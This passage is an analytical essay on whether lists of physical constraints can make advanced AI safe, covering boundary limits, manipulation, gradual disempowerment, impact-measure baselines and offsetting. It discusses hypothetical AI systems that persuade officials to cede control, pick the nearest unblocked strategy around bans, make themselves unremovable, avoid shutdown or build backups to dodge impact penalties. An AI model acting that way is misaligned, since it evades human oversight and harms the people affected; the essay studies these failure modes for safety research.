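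Critch uses two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, to suggest how consent might work. Paramecia are single-celled organisms that swap DNA. Alex opens its boundary, and Bailey's usual decision process keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up too. Something crosses Bailey's boundary, but Critch does not count this as a violation because it happened according to Bailey's own decision rule. By the same reasoning, surgery is permissible when the patient's own decision process produced the consent.

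The surgeon example also appears in the comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), where a critic cited it as an ethical intrusion. The reply was that consent removes the conflict, although in many other cases consent does not cancel a violation. Critch's rule works poorly for a patient who arrives unconscious after an accident and cannot decide. It also works poorly for a patient whom an AI has talked into an unnecessary operation, because that patient did decide. To exclude that operation, the rule needs a way to recognise manipulation.

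Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple expected boundaries to work against violence and pandemics. He did not expect them to stop people dying of cancer, because cancer grows inside a person's boundary. This limitation is reasonable for a constraint that aims only at existential safety, since cancer does not threaten humanity with extinction. A carcinogen released by an AI would be different because it would enter the body from outside, by a route that the senses do not register.

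A commenter on Chipmonk's post raised the harder biological case of viruses, which generally enter a cell because the cell lets them in, not by breaking through its membrane. The cell also lets in nutrients, and the commenter could not see how to distinguish the two without referring to the cell's preferences. Dalrymple's definition distinguishes them by their effects. A nutrient keeps the cell working as a model of a healthy cell predicts, while a virus makes the cell depart from that model by producing more viruses. But this depends on using a healthy cell as the standard instead of a typical one. More than 90% of adults carry the Epstein–Barr virus, so that infection would count as normal in a model of the typical adult.

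### Manipulation through ordinary channels

Dalrymple calls advertising a "weak point" of the concept. Persuasion enters through the eyes and ears, a channel the definition leaves open. In the coin example, the lamp determined the woman's movements as completely as the electrode did, but infiltration was 0 with the lamp. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* made the same point about security, that knowing an attacker can reach a person only through the expected channel is not much help if the attacker is good at using it.

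The piercing definition handles superstimuli better than infiltration does, because an unprecedented superstimulus would make a model of normal human interaction predict badly. But the definition would also permit every technique that advertisers use now, which Dalrymple considers "already pretty bad". An AI could do great damage with only familiar techniques by choosing the most effective one for each of a billion people.

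One of two possible additions he mentions is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Isolated AI systems of roughly human ability would examine each proposed action and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. The restriction would be severe, and a commenter replied that it was probably unattainable because companies and countries already use AI against one another commercially. It would also be an act constraint, and enforcing it would depend on the supervising AIs' judgement.

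The other addition is a formal criterion for deception, proposed by the writer Mariven. To apply it, drafters would have to model people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which Dalrymple admits is not fully accurate as science. Physical limits were supposed to make modelling minds unnecessary. A test for deception would also miss an AI that steered people's behaviour without misleading them, by choosing which true facts to show them and when.

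Manipulation matters more to the boundary limit than cancer does, because an AI system could take control by persuading officials to hand over their authority. Dalrymple asked for more research on this problem and a wider range of approaches.

### The critics' dilemma

Another commenter on Chipmonk's post argued that every definition of a membrane will fail in at least one of two ways. Either it is easy to describe a way to torture or destroy a person without piercing the membrane, or ordinary life pierces it so constantly that the definition is unworkable. As an example of the second failure, the commenter imagined someone who declares the entire US state where they live to be their membrane. That person might be safe if nothing ever pierced it, but millions of neighbours with equally large membranes would pierce it every day. Society would then need rules about which intrusions people implicitly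 accept, and those rules, rather than the membranes, would determine what people are protected from.

Other commenters gave examples of harm that doesn't involve piercing a boundary. Suppose Bob wants to hurt Steve and remembers him well enough to know what he would care about. Bob could create artificial minds that matter to Steve and make them suffer, without telling Steve or touching him. The commenter who described this case accepted that drafters could add a rule against it. But a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve would look for methods that no human had thought of, and rules against the known ones would not stop it. In the comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a critic imagined an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to, then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, though the AI has not crossed any boundary. Someone replied that if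 the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, but this replaces the causal definition with a rule about contracts.

One participant who supported the research nevertheless conjectured a general version of the dilemma. A rule that refers only to the state of the membrane, and not to anything inside it, would almost always be either too weak to keep adversaries from damaging the inside or so strict that it frustrates what the person inside wants. Nobody has proved this, and the same participant pointed out that the original critic had not proved the dilemma for every possible membrane.

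The best reply to the dilemma is that a boundary limit does not have to keep everyone safe from everything. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* claims only that the absence of piercing captures a good part of safety, and Dalrymple always intended to combine the limit with other conditions. A list for existential safety can permit Bob's terrible cruelty to Steve as long as it excludes the routes to extinction and permanent loss of control. Violence and engineered pandemics pierce boundaries under almost any interpretation, and positive goals for food, water and air would address starvation and suffocation.

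This reply rebuts the demand for complete safety, but it doesn't show that the boundary limit can be the core of a sufficient list of constraints. The critic's two failures recur when the limit is applied to speech. A definition that permits ordinary persuasion would still allow persuasion that leads to a loss of control, while a ban on communication would forbid tutoring, medical advice and most of what people now use AI for. A definition in between would need a way to recognise manipulation, and Dalrymple's two suggestions don't provide a satisfactory one.

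### Finding the boundaries

An AI has to locate people's boundaries before it can respect them. One approach is to search for causal relationships by experiment. DeepMind (2022) proposed formally defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions began to influence the world differently. An investigator could therefore look for agents by changing the effects of actions and observing which systems adapt.

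Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) describes a program that tries to find agents using only recorded data. The program receives unlabelled measurements from a simulation containing several simple agents. It discards variables that rarely change, groups the rest by mutual information and tests whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. Once the test succeeds, it classifies the variables in each group as sensory, active or internal.

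The program worked on simple agents but soon began treating agents that interacted or shared resources as one. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sunlight. These errors would be serious in a system meant to protect people. A couple who live together interact often, and if the program treated them as one agent, violence between them would occur inside their shared blanket without crossing it. Zarncke also notes that the method needs data about an agent's interior, which nobody can fully observe in a human.

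Drafters could avoid the search by listing human bodies as the things to protect. When someone suggested this under Chipmonk's post, another commenter asked what would happen to dogs, or to people outside the protected group. Pregnancy would be difficult for either method, as a commenter on Critch's post observed, because a baby acquires its boundaries gradually.

Theoretical work since 2024 has described boundaries more precisely. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) applies the Markov blanket condition to whole paths through time instead of single states. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) divides the blanket into sensory and active processes, much as Critch does, and *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) defines an explicit boundary for agents that are themselves part of a larger computation. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy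 Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no blanket with a density between 0 and 1 at each point in space. This suits real boundaries, which all leak, but a specification based on it would have to state how large a fall in density counts as a violation.

The programme that Dalrymple founded has taken up other problems. Ammann's 2026 thesis lists dozens of possible applications, from cryptographic libraries to water treatment, but protecting people's boundaries is not among them. The closest is controlling robots that work around humans.

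Dalrymple has changed his approach too. His original plan assumed that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, which he no longer believes, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), he argued that leading language models had come to grasp what it means to be good, rather than just mirroring human values. These views are reasons to rely less on a minimal list of prohibitions, but they are not evidence that the boundary definition fails.

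Dalrymple still holds part of the old idea. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026), a conversation with the interviewer Vals, he predicts that independent minds will broadly agree on a principle of non-coercion. He doubts that they would all agree on "one human, one vote", because individuals are difficult to identify in general. A limit that protects each person's boundary has the same problem.

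## Serious harms that leave the listed quantities unchanged

Each kind of limit misses some harms, but drafters could put several kinds on one list. A plan that stays under the energy cap might still exceed the casualty threshold or pierce somebody's boundary. Critics of the deontic sufficiency hypothesis expect the combined list to fail too. Their omission argument runs as follows:

1. Any finite list of limits leaves out something that matters.
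2. A strong optimiser sacrifices what the list leaves out to gain more of what it is rewarded for.
3. So a finite list does not make a strong optimiser safe.

### How much a short list can cover

The commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* who rejects all finite lists sees ethics as a style of behaviour that many theories describe, perhaps infinitely many, with none completely covering the others. The commenter may be right that no simple rule could capture ethics, but Dalrymple only needs a list that keeps humanity alive and in control of its future.

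A finite list of constraints can cover survival. The single condition "at least a billion people are alive at every moment this century" rules out mass death from pathogens, bombs and methods that nobody has invented.

A harder problem is that a condition may not register the harm in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes completed extinction from the loss of humanity's ability to reproduce. If an AI system released a compound that left everyone healthy but sterile, nobody would die of it, and the population would stay above a billion for decades. One chemical plant might be able to make the compound. Births would begin to fall about nine months after the release. Drafters who thought of this case could fix this omission by treating sterility as an injury.

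Loss of control is harder to add to the list. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course and of any realistic way to regain it, which they say could happen while people survive and prosper. "Meaningful influence" has no unit. Existential safety includes control, so a list limited to joules, deaths and bodies omits part of what it is meant to protect, unless some physical quantity can stand in for control.

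### What an optimiser does to omitted goods

The claim about optimisers has a mathematical version. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a set of attributes that people care about. They make four assumptions:

- People's utility U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
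- Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.
- The AI's objective depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. The AI pushes this objective as high as the world allows.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that the AI could otherwise lower the missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective, and score higher.

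This need not be a disaster, because some floors are tolerable. The main theorem adds the condition that, for every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u to people form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worth less than u. Under this condition, any incomplete objective eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that at least one missing attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, this loss is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete objective.

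Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each has a score, and utility is the sum of the four scores, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. If the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for example, utility is 16. It can rise to 20 as the scores even out at 5 each, so designers who tested the system early would see only improvement. If diversity and well-being then fall to zero, utility drops to about 14.1.

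The weakest assumption is that every good competes with every other. A steelworks needs healthy workers, so an AI that maximised steel output would have a reason to look after their health even if nobody had mentioned it, but only for as long as the steelworks needed workers.

The theorem also requires an objective that always rises with its attributes. The scores in the specifications Dalrymple recommends stop rising at 0, so the theorem does not apply to these specifications on their own, though it does apply to an open-ended task that an AI pursues within one.

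### A budget of thirty

A small example shows how much depends on the task. Three goods, x, y and z, start at 10 each and share a budget of 30. Their value to people is √x + √y + √z, and none can fall below zero. The AI's objective counts only x, and the drafters have thought to protect y but not z.

| Assignment | A result it permits (x, y, z) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 10, 10) | 9.49 |
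| Maximise x | (30, 0, 0) | 5.48 |
| Maximise x, with y ≥ 10 | (20, 10, 0) | 7.63 |
| Reach x = 11, with y ≥ 10 | (11, 10, 9) | 9.48 |
| Reach x = 11, with y ≥ 10 | (11, 10, 0) | 6.48 |

In the theorem's terms, the constraint raises the floor of y from 0 to 10 and leaves the floor of z at 0. The maximiser therefore reduces z to 0. Protecting y alone still gives a better result than protecting nothing, with a value of 7.63 instead of 5.48.

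A partial list can also make things worse. If the task is to reach exactly x = 20, an AI without constraints could take five units from each of the other goods, leaving (20, 5, 5), worth 8.94. Once the drafters require y ≥ 10, the AI can reach 20 only by taking all ten units from z, the unlisted good, which lowers the value to 7.63.

Asking only for x = 11 removes the incentive to strip z, because one unit is enough. But the assignment places no condition on the other nine. An AI can complete the task and respect the limit whether it leaves them alone or destroys them. Which it does depends on something outside the assignment, such as which plan is quicker or which it finds first. It might even convert z into a reserve to be more certain of reaching 11.

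This gap would close if the AI were what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call efficient, meaning that it changes no attribute more than its gains require. An efficient AI told to reach x = 11 would choose (11, 10, 9), because destroying the rest of z gains nothing. But efficiency is an extra property that somebody has to build in and check, and it applies to every attribute, including ones the drafters forgot.

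### The nearest unblocked strategy

Drafters could also extend the list whenever they discover another harm. Yudkowsky doubts that the list would ever be complete. If an AI's objective favours a plan and its programmers ban that plan, the AI will tend to choose the most similar plan that the ban does not cover. He calls this the nearest unblocked strategy.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts planning to invent a new one. After broader bans, it considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying people to administer it, then running an advertising campaign. After one more penalty,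 it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems to be solved. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will.

Yudkowsky gives three conditions for this problem:

- **Search.** The AI looks for whatever serves its objective, so a similar plan may succeed for the same reason as the banned one.
- **A rich domain.** There are too many similar plans for anyone to list them all. Noughts and crosses does not meet this condition, because a programmer can check every square.
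- **No exact test of value.** The programmers cannot state precisely what they want. Chess does not meet this condition, because the rules define a win.

The pattern also occurs in practice. When a government closes a tax loophole, accountants often find a similar one. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an example from early AI. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame, and after the organisers changed the rules, it found new strategies similar to the old ones.

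Outcome constraints handle this better than the bans in the heroin story, most of which concern means. The constraint "nobody's blood contains heroin" covers the machine, the paid helpers and the advertising campaign. However, the AI can still look for similar outcomes that the constraints don't rule out. A cap on deaths permits permanent comas. If the drafters also cap injuries, the AI could confine people in comfortable houses. If they add a boundary limit that forbids locking the doors, the AI could make life indoors so pleasant that nobody leaves.

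One possible remedy is for the AI to learn the purpose behind its restrictions. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, and gets a new rule each time. A better robot would infer that it should not break vases at all. Ideally, a varied set of rules about vases, cats and paintings would let an AI work out that it should not imprison children.

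A commenter supported this by citing evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and arguing that "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another commenter pointed out that the simplest pattern is sometimes the wrong one. If people press a button to reward the AI, "make people press the button" may be a simpler explanation of the evidence than "do what they want". The post's author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with it. An AI that infers the purpose of its limits would also be learning a theory of human values, which the physical approach was meant to avoid.

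In the comments on Arbital's article, a critic agreed that repeated patching looks hopeless, but doubted that sensible people would build a maximiser and rely on ad hoc penalties to restrain it. Yudkowsky replied that he expects advanced systems to search for the best option among many anyway. If the critic is right, the answer is to avoid open-ended objectives, as Dalrymple also recommends. Dalrymple's search for abhorrent histories that satisfy the listed constraints amounts to patching before deployment. This is much safer than patching afterwards, but the AI services that invent the histories must be about as good at finding gaps as the system being constrained.

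### Losing influence by degrees

A harm can also develop without anyone looking for a gap. In 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a scenario they called gradual disempowerment, in which nobody seizes power and AI makes no sudden leap. According to the summary in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), AI replaces people as workers and economic decision-makers, AI-generated material reshapes culture, and AI runs the state as an effective bureaucracy in which citizens have no real say. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and in practice nobody can reverse the process.

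Companies and governments treat people well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles, this reason disappears, even with no change in the law. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) links this scenario to competition. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, the teams may take over important work even when the results consistently depart from human values.

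Jedlička objects that the scenario leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the decline towards catastrophe but none that slows it. People respond to expectations as well as events. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail, and fear of AI could likewise provoke mass movements and political conflict long before AI is powerful enough to justify that fear. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that opposition would succeed or that a specification would detect the decline first.

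Another objection is that somebody would still own the AI. If machines did all the work, shareholders would collect the profits and could stop using any system that no longer served them, so the more likely danger is that a few people gain far too much power. That would still be bad for everyone else, and it would also leave energy use and deaths unchanged.

Obedient AI would help people avoid harms that one person can stop, since they could ask their AI systems where events were heading and then change course. It would help less when stopping the harm also depends on competitors. For example, a company whose managers review every decision could lose customers to a faster rival that has stopped reviewing its own. Even if the company's AI explained the danger perfectly, the company might still be unable to make the rival slow down.

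Statisticians could measure some of the decline, for example if the share of national income that people earn from work fell from 60% to 20% over fifteen years. But the same fall could happen because citizens had become powerless or because they had voted themselves a generous share of the profits from automation, and a limit that kept income from work above 50% of national income would forbid both.

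Counting how often people defer to AI has the same weakness. *Who's in Charge?* argues that deference isn't inherently harmful, and that its harm depends partly on whether it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not authentically theirs. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that, in institutions, delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people who can still overrule the system, replace it or change the arrangement. People may not use those abilities for years, so a record of past decisions may not show whether they still have them.

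*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect a subtle loss of control until they have already given up their authority. For example, officers might approve 99% of an AI's recommendations because the recommendations are excellent or because the officers have stopped checking. An inspector could find out which by planting 20 bad recommendations and counting how many the officers reject. If they reject only 3, they have mostly stopped checking. This test could give early warning, but someone has to judge which recommendations are bad, so it isn't a purely physical measurement.

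*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a formal index for one person who takes advice from an AI:

Disₜ = V_alone − E[Vₜ].

V_alone is what the person could originally have achieved without the AI, and E[Vₜ] is the expected value of the course their behaviour is now on, both judged by their original goals. If someone could have achieved 70 alone and is now heading for 55, the index is 15. The index can show a loss even when the person is healthy, rich and content. But no instrument can measure either value. The index also depends on knowing the person's goals, and its baseline stays at their original abilities even though unassisted skill fades with disuse.

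### Entrenchment and dependence

Permanent rule by one group is easier to connect to physical quantities, because rulers need the means to enforce their will. Many past regimes fell because soldiers refused to fire or officials stopped cooperating. A group with enough robots and AI administrators would not need human soldiers or officials. If there were a cap on one organisation's share of the world's computing power or armed robots, a breach could reveal the danger years before the takeover.

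A cap on the concentration of computing power would have to track who controls the computers, not just who owns them. Suppose five companies each own a fifth of the world's computing power. A common index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares, is 0.20. If one faction secretly directs three of the companies, the index based on control is 0.44, although no chip has moved and the ownership records are correct. The cap would also treat an elected government and a dictatorship alike if they controlled the same computers.

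Measurements taken on a single day cannot show that an arrangement is permanent. A junta that will fall in five years and one that will last for centuries could have the same number of chips and soldiers the morning after the coup. A limit must therefore forbid the conditions that make permanence likely, and it will also forbid some temporary arrangements.

Dependence on AI looks harmless while it develops. If an AI ran the economy until people forgot how to, and then stopped, every minimum for food and water would be met until the day it stopped, because these minimums don't measure whether people can still provide for themselves.

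Once a year, a city could measure that ability by switching off the AI that runs its waterworks and timing how long the staff take to restore the supply by hand. The drafters might set a limit of 24 hours. If the time rose from 3 hours to 9 and then to 17 over several years, the city could train more staff before reaching the limit. A physical limit could therefore detect dependence more reliably than the other two harms.

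Drilling each system separately can still give misleading results. The waterworks may pass its drill because the electricity grid is running, and the grid may pass because the telephone network is running. If the AI systems behind all three stopped together, each recovery would have to wait for the others. A drill that stopped all three at once would be more informative, but it could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

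### Casting the net wide

Proponents of physical limits can accept that their lists will have gaps and still draft them to cover far more than seems necessary. If the drafters in the budget example required both y and z to stay at or above 8, an AI that maximised x would stop at (14, 8, 8), which is worth 9.40, only slightly less than the original 9.49. The drafters would need a limit broad enough to include z, but they would not need to know how much people value it.

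This addresses the theorem, in which losses become severe only if some omitted attribute can fall very low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a related result, that if an AI has a suitable objective and keeps every omitted attribute exactly where it started, its gains are real gains for people. This condition can be demanding. In the budget example, with y and z fixed at 10 and the budget already spent, x could not rise at all.

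Dalrymple and colleagues also build caution into the world model, which should, where feasible, overestimate the range of effects an AI might have. If modellers are unsure whether a chemical reaches the groundwater, the model should include the possibility that it does. This protects the listed quantities from mistakes about cause and effect, but it does not protect quantities that nobody listed.

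Yudkowsky prefers that designers approve conservative categories of plans and results, and that the AI stay within them, instead of being allowed to do everything except known dangers. An AI controlling a steel furnace, for example, might be permitted to adjust only temperature and airflow. An approved list fails more safely because forgetting an item makes the AI less useful instead of more dangerous.

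Like energy caps, even broad limits on each system can miss harms that many systems cause together, such as gradual disempowerment. If 10,000 AI systems are each allowed to eliminate 0.01% of a country's jobs, together they can eliminate every job without any system exceeding its limit.

### Tasks that end

Giving an AI a bounded task reduces the pressure to change quantities the list omits. A commenter on David "davidad" Dalrymple's 2022 proposal illustrated the approach with an AI that must put two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate and then shut down. Growing them would take very advanced biotechnology, but the task has a definite end. The commenter's specification requires a high probability that the strawberries reach the plate and that the plan "has no other high-level effect".

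That last clause serves the same purpose as efficiency in the budget example. Without it, a plan that produced the strawberries and also destroyed a city would meet the specification. But including the clause requires drafters to define "high-level effect", which brings back the problems of impact measures. A bounded task therefore makes a harmless plan easier to find, but the list still has to exclude harmful plans.

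Dalrymple also relies on deadlines. He is fairly confident that if an AI's rewards stop at a fixed time, a system that performs well can avoid lock-in, an arrangement that nobody can later undo. Suppose a system would lose 5 points now by making itself impossible to remove, then gain 1 point a month from the seventh month onwards. It would end up 3 points worse off over an eight-month task, but 1 point better off over twelve months and 349 points better off over thirty years.

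A deadline therefore removes the incentive only if it arrives before the investment pays off. Dalrymple's bound of several decades on the top-level policy would leave time for many such investments to pay off. He presents this length as a compromise between limiting the harm from some kinds of lock-in and giving researchers time to solve a more ambitious version of the problem.

Deadlines are also weaker against harms that nobody intends. If each one-year task reduces people's influence over their institutions by 3%, and the limit is 5% a year, every task passes, but after thirty of them only about 40% of the original influence remains. Measuring every task against the same starting year would reveal the decline, but nobody has a measure of influence.

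The best argument for short tasks is that they give people regular chances to correct the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this as a person who inspects the world at fixed intervals and can replace the AI's objective or switch the AI off. If the AI is efficient and changes the world slowly compared with the intervals, the person can choose objectives that make every step an improvement, until all the goods that matter most are in balance. If the AI is not efficient, the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off immediately. The person must also remain able to notice what has gone wrong and change the objective, and gradual disempowerment would erode that ability.

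### Preventing the worst

Dalrymple's most direct reply is that a list can prevent the worst outcomes even if it doesn't secure everything good. Losing something good that the list omits may be sad but not catastrophic.

The budget example supports him if the goods add up. Suppose a value below 5 counts as a catastrophe and the list requires x and y to stay at or above 10. Even if z falls to zero, the value cannot drop below 6.32, so the drafters have ruled out catastrophe without mentioning z or knowing what it is.

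The result changes if people need all three goods together. Let the value be the cube root of x × y × z, which starts at 10 and falls to zero at (20, 10, 0). For example, no amount of food makes up for a lack of breathable air. The omission argument therefore succeeds against a list that omits something on which everything else depends, but not against one that omits only goods people can live without.

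Loss of human control could belong in either group. Kulveit and colleagues think people who lost their influence might eventually lose the resources they live on, and perhaps go extinct. A proponent of physical limits could answer that if the limits constrained every powerful AI, the guaranteed minimums of food, water and safety would hold even for people who were no longer in control. But those people would depend permanently on the drafters having chosen the right minimums, because they could no longer change them.

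## Which alternative course of events an outcome is compared with

About 62 million people die every year, so no AI system could keep a worldwide limit of "no more than 50 deaths". Drafters have to count additional deaths instead, which requires a baseline, the state or course of events with which they compare the actual outcome. If D(τ) is the number of deaths in the actual history τ, and D(τ₀) is the number in the baseline history τ₀, the limit becomes

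D(τ) − D(τ₀) ≤ 50.

Officials can count the deaths in τ, but if τ₀ never happened, they can only estimate the deaths in it. People who agree about every actual death may therefore still disagree about whether the AI stayed within the limit.

### Three baselines and one cure

Suppose an AI system treats everyone at risk of a disease that kills a million people a year. The treatment, given on January 1, ends the disease but kills 10,000 people who would never have caught it. Deaths for the year fall from 62,000,000 to 61,010,000.

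*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines for an AI agent that acts in steps. These baselines give very different results for the cure.

| Baseline | Comparison world | Additional deaths by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world on the day the AI began | 61,010,000, because nobody had yet died |
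| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing from the beginning | −990,000 |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the AI had left out only its latest action | −990,000, all forecast on the day of the treatment, and 0 for each later day of inactivity |

Under the starting-state baseline, every death counts against the AI, whatever the cause. This gives the AI a reason to resist natural change, for example by keeping dying patients on ventilators against their wishes.

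The inaction baseline leaves out deaths that would have happened anyway. But if the limit penalizes any difference from the baseline, including a fall in deaths, the AI has a reason to cancel its own success, which researchers call offsetting. Arbital's example is an AI that cures cancer and then takes steps to keep the annual death statistics constant. Here that would mean killing 990,000 people. Yudkowsky's AI destroys Florida for the same reason, to make up for a hurricane that its answer prevented.

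If the limit counts only increases in deaths, the AI has no reason to offset the lives it saved. But those lives would still be subtracted from the deaths it causes, so it could kill another 990,050 people without exceeding the limit of 50 additional deaths.

Stepwise inaction removes the motive for offsetting, because once the disease is gone, its absence is part of the baseline. But any damage the AI has already set in motion is part of the baseline too. Suppose the treatment kills 10,000 people by slowly destroying the liver, and in March the AI could send out an antidote. The AI was already penalized for those deaths in January, when it gave the treatment. By March, doing nothing leads to the same deaths, so the AI gains nothing by preventing them. If it is penalized for any difference from the baseline, it is even penalized for sending the antidote.

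A cap on each step, like a yearly cap on lost influence, would miss harm that comes in small amounts. If the AI spread the treatment evenly over the year, each day would add about 27 deaths, well below a daily cap of 50.

### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, combining each one with several measures of how far the world had moved from it. Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

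d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x. It is 0 if the agent could never get there and, in the version that accounts for time, 0.99ⁿ if the trip takes n steps. Ignoring time, if there are ten states and the agent could have reached all of them but can reach only six after breaking a vase, the penalty is 0.4.

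In a game called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. In Vase, the agent earns 50 points for rescuing a vase that would break at the end of a belt, and it should then leave the vase alone. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner.

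Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 rounds. The researchers tried eight weights for the penalty, kept the best one, and averaged the results of 20 repetitions. The table shows the results for relative reachability, with time taken into account.

| Game | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Fail: takes the person's food away | Pass | Pass |
| Vase | Pass | Fail: puts the vase back on the belt | Pass |
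| Box | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The penalties caused the failures in Sushi and Vase. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, while the failing agents scored 0. The failure in Vase also disappeared when the penalty ignored time and counted only losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so that penalty did not apply to it and the agent had nothing to offset.

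These proof-of-concept games avoided the main practical difficulty because "do nothing" was an available move and the researchers gave the agents a perfect model of its consequences.

### Offsetting that people want

The 2018 results supported stepwise inaction, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) recommended the inaction baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not cancel that penalty. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the door stayed shut, so the agent has a reason to close it. Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but one that people want.

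The same work gives a formal test for interference, the fault in Sushi. Take away the reward for the task, leaving only the side-effect term, and let W be the total that a policy then earns from the starting state s₀. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy π does better than the baseline policy π′:

W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀).

An AI with no task should have nothing to gain by acting. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method meets this requirement in worlds without chance events. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described a problem that arises in worlds with them. If a person has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi, the agent should leave the dish alone when the person would have come, and should not destroy it when they wouldn't. Averaging over the two cases gives the wrong comparison for both, and she had no satisfactory replacement.

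Krakovna suggested dealing with unwanted offsetting by changing the reward for the task. An agent that earned points for every moment the vase was intact would not put it back on the belt. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked how this could work for a cancer cure, whose good effects include everything people do with their extra years. Krakovna agreed that such effects would be difficult to list. She also mentioned resetting the baseline once the task is complete, but called this "a bit hacky".

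Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give three reasons to doubt that a better reward would be enough. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of finishing its task. Some tasks have no finished state. And an agent that keeps earning points after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest instead that an agent should undo changes that were only a means to its task, such as an open door, and keep the changes that were the purpose of the task.

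This works for the cure, where the fall in deaths is the goal and the liver damage is a side effect. It works less well for effects that are neither the goal nor a means to it. Arbital notes that a cancer cure lowers hospital incomes and increases the population, and that people would accept both. But exempting all consequences that occur after the task is complete would also exempt a cure that replicated itself until it consumed the biosphere. A narrower exemption requires somebody to decide which consequences are acceptable, so the baseline would contain some of the value judgements that physical limits were supposed to avoid.

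### Two AIs that would replace each other

The inaction baseline can also miss deaths when more than one AI is available. Suppose two systems share the work of giving out the treatment, and each would treat everyone if the other did nothing. If either had done nothing, the same 10,000 people would still have died, so neither system causes additional deaths compared with its own inaction.

Arbital credits this observation to Armstrong and adds that an AI could create the situation by building its own backup. Building the backup would look harmless, because the two AIs together would do the same things as the original alone. From then on, neither would count as having much effect.

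As with the two AIs that poison the same town, drafters would need a rule for which systems to count together, and competition makes that rule hard to write. If five companies would each have released much the same system within a month, any one release makes little difference, even though the five together have a large effect.

### Two formulas for harm

Philosophers were debating such comparisons before AI researchers took them up. On the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The philosopher Ben Bradley thought the counterexamples to this account seemed fatal and that no alternative had caught on. He called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing it with better-behaved concepts. Two groups of researchers have since tried to rescue the concept with causal models, sets of equations that describe how each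 event depends on others.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what an agent did with a default action, which need not be doing nothing. If the agent takes action a in circumstances x and the result is y, the harm is

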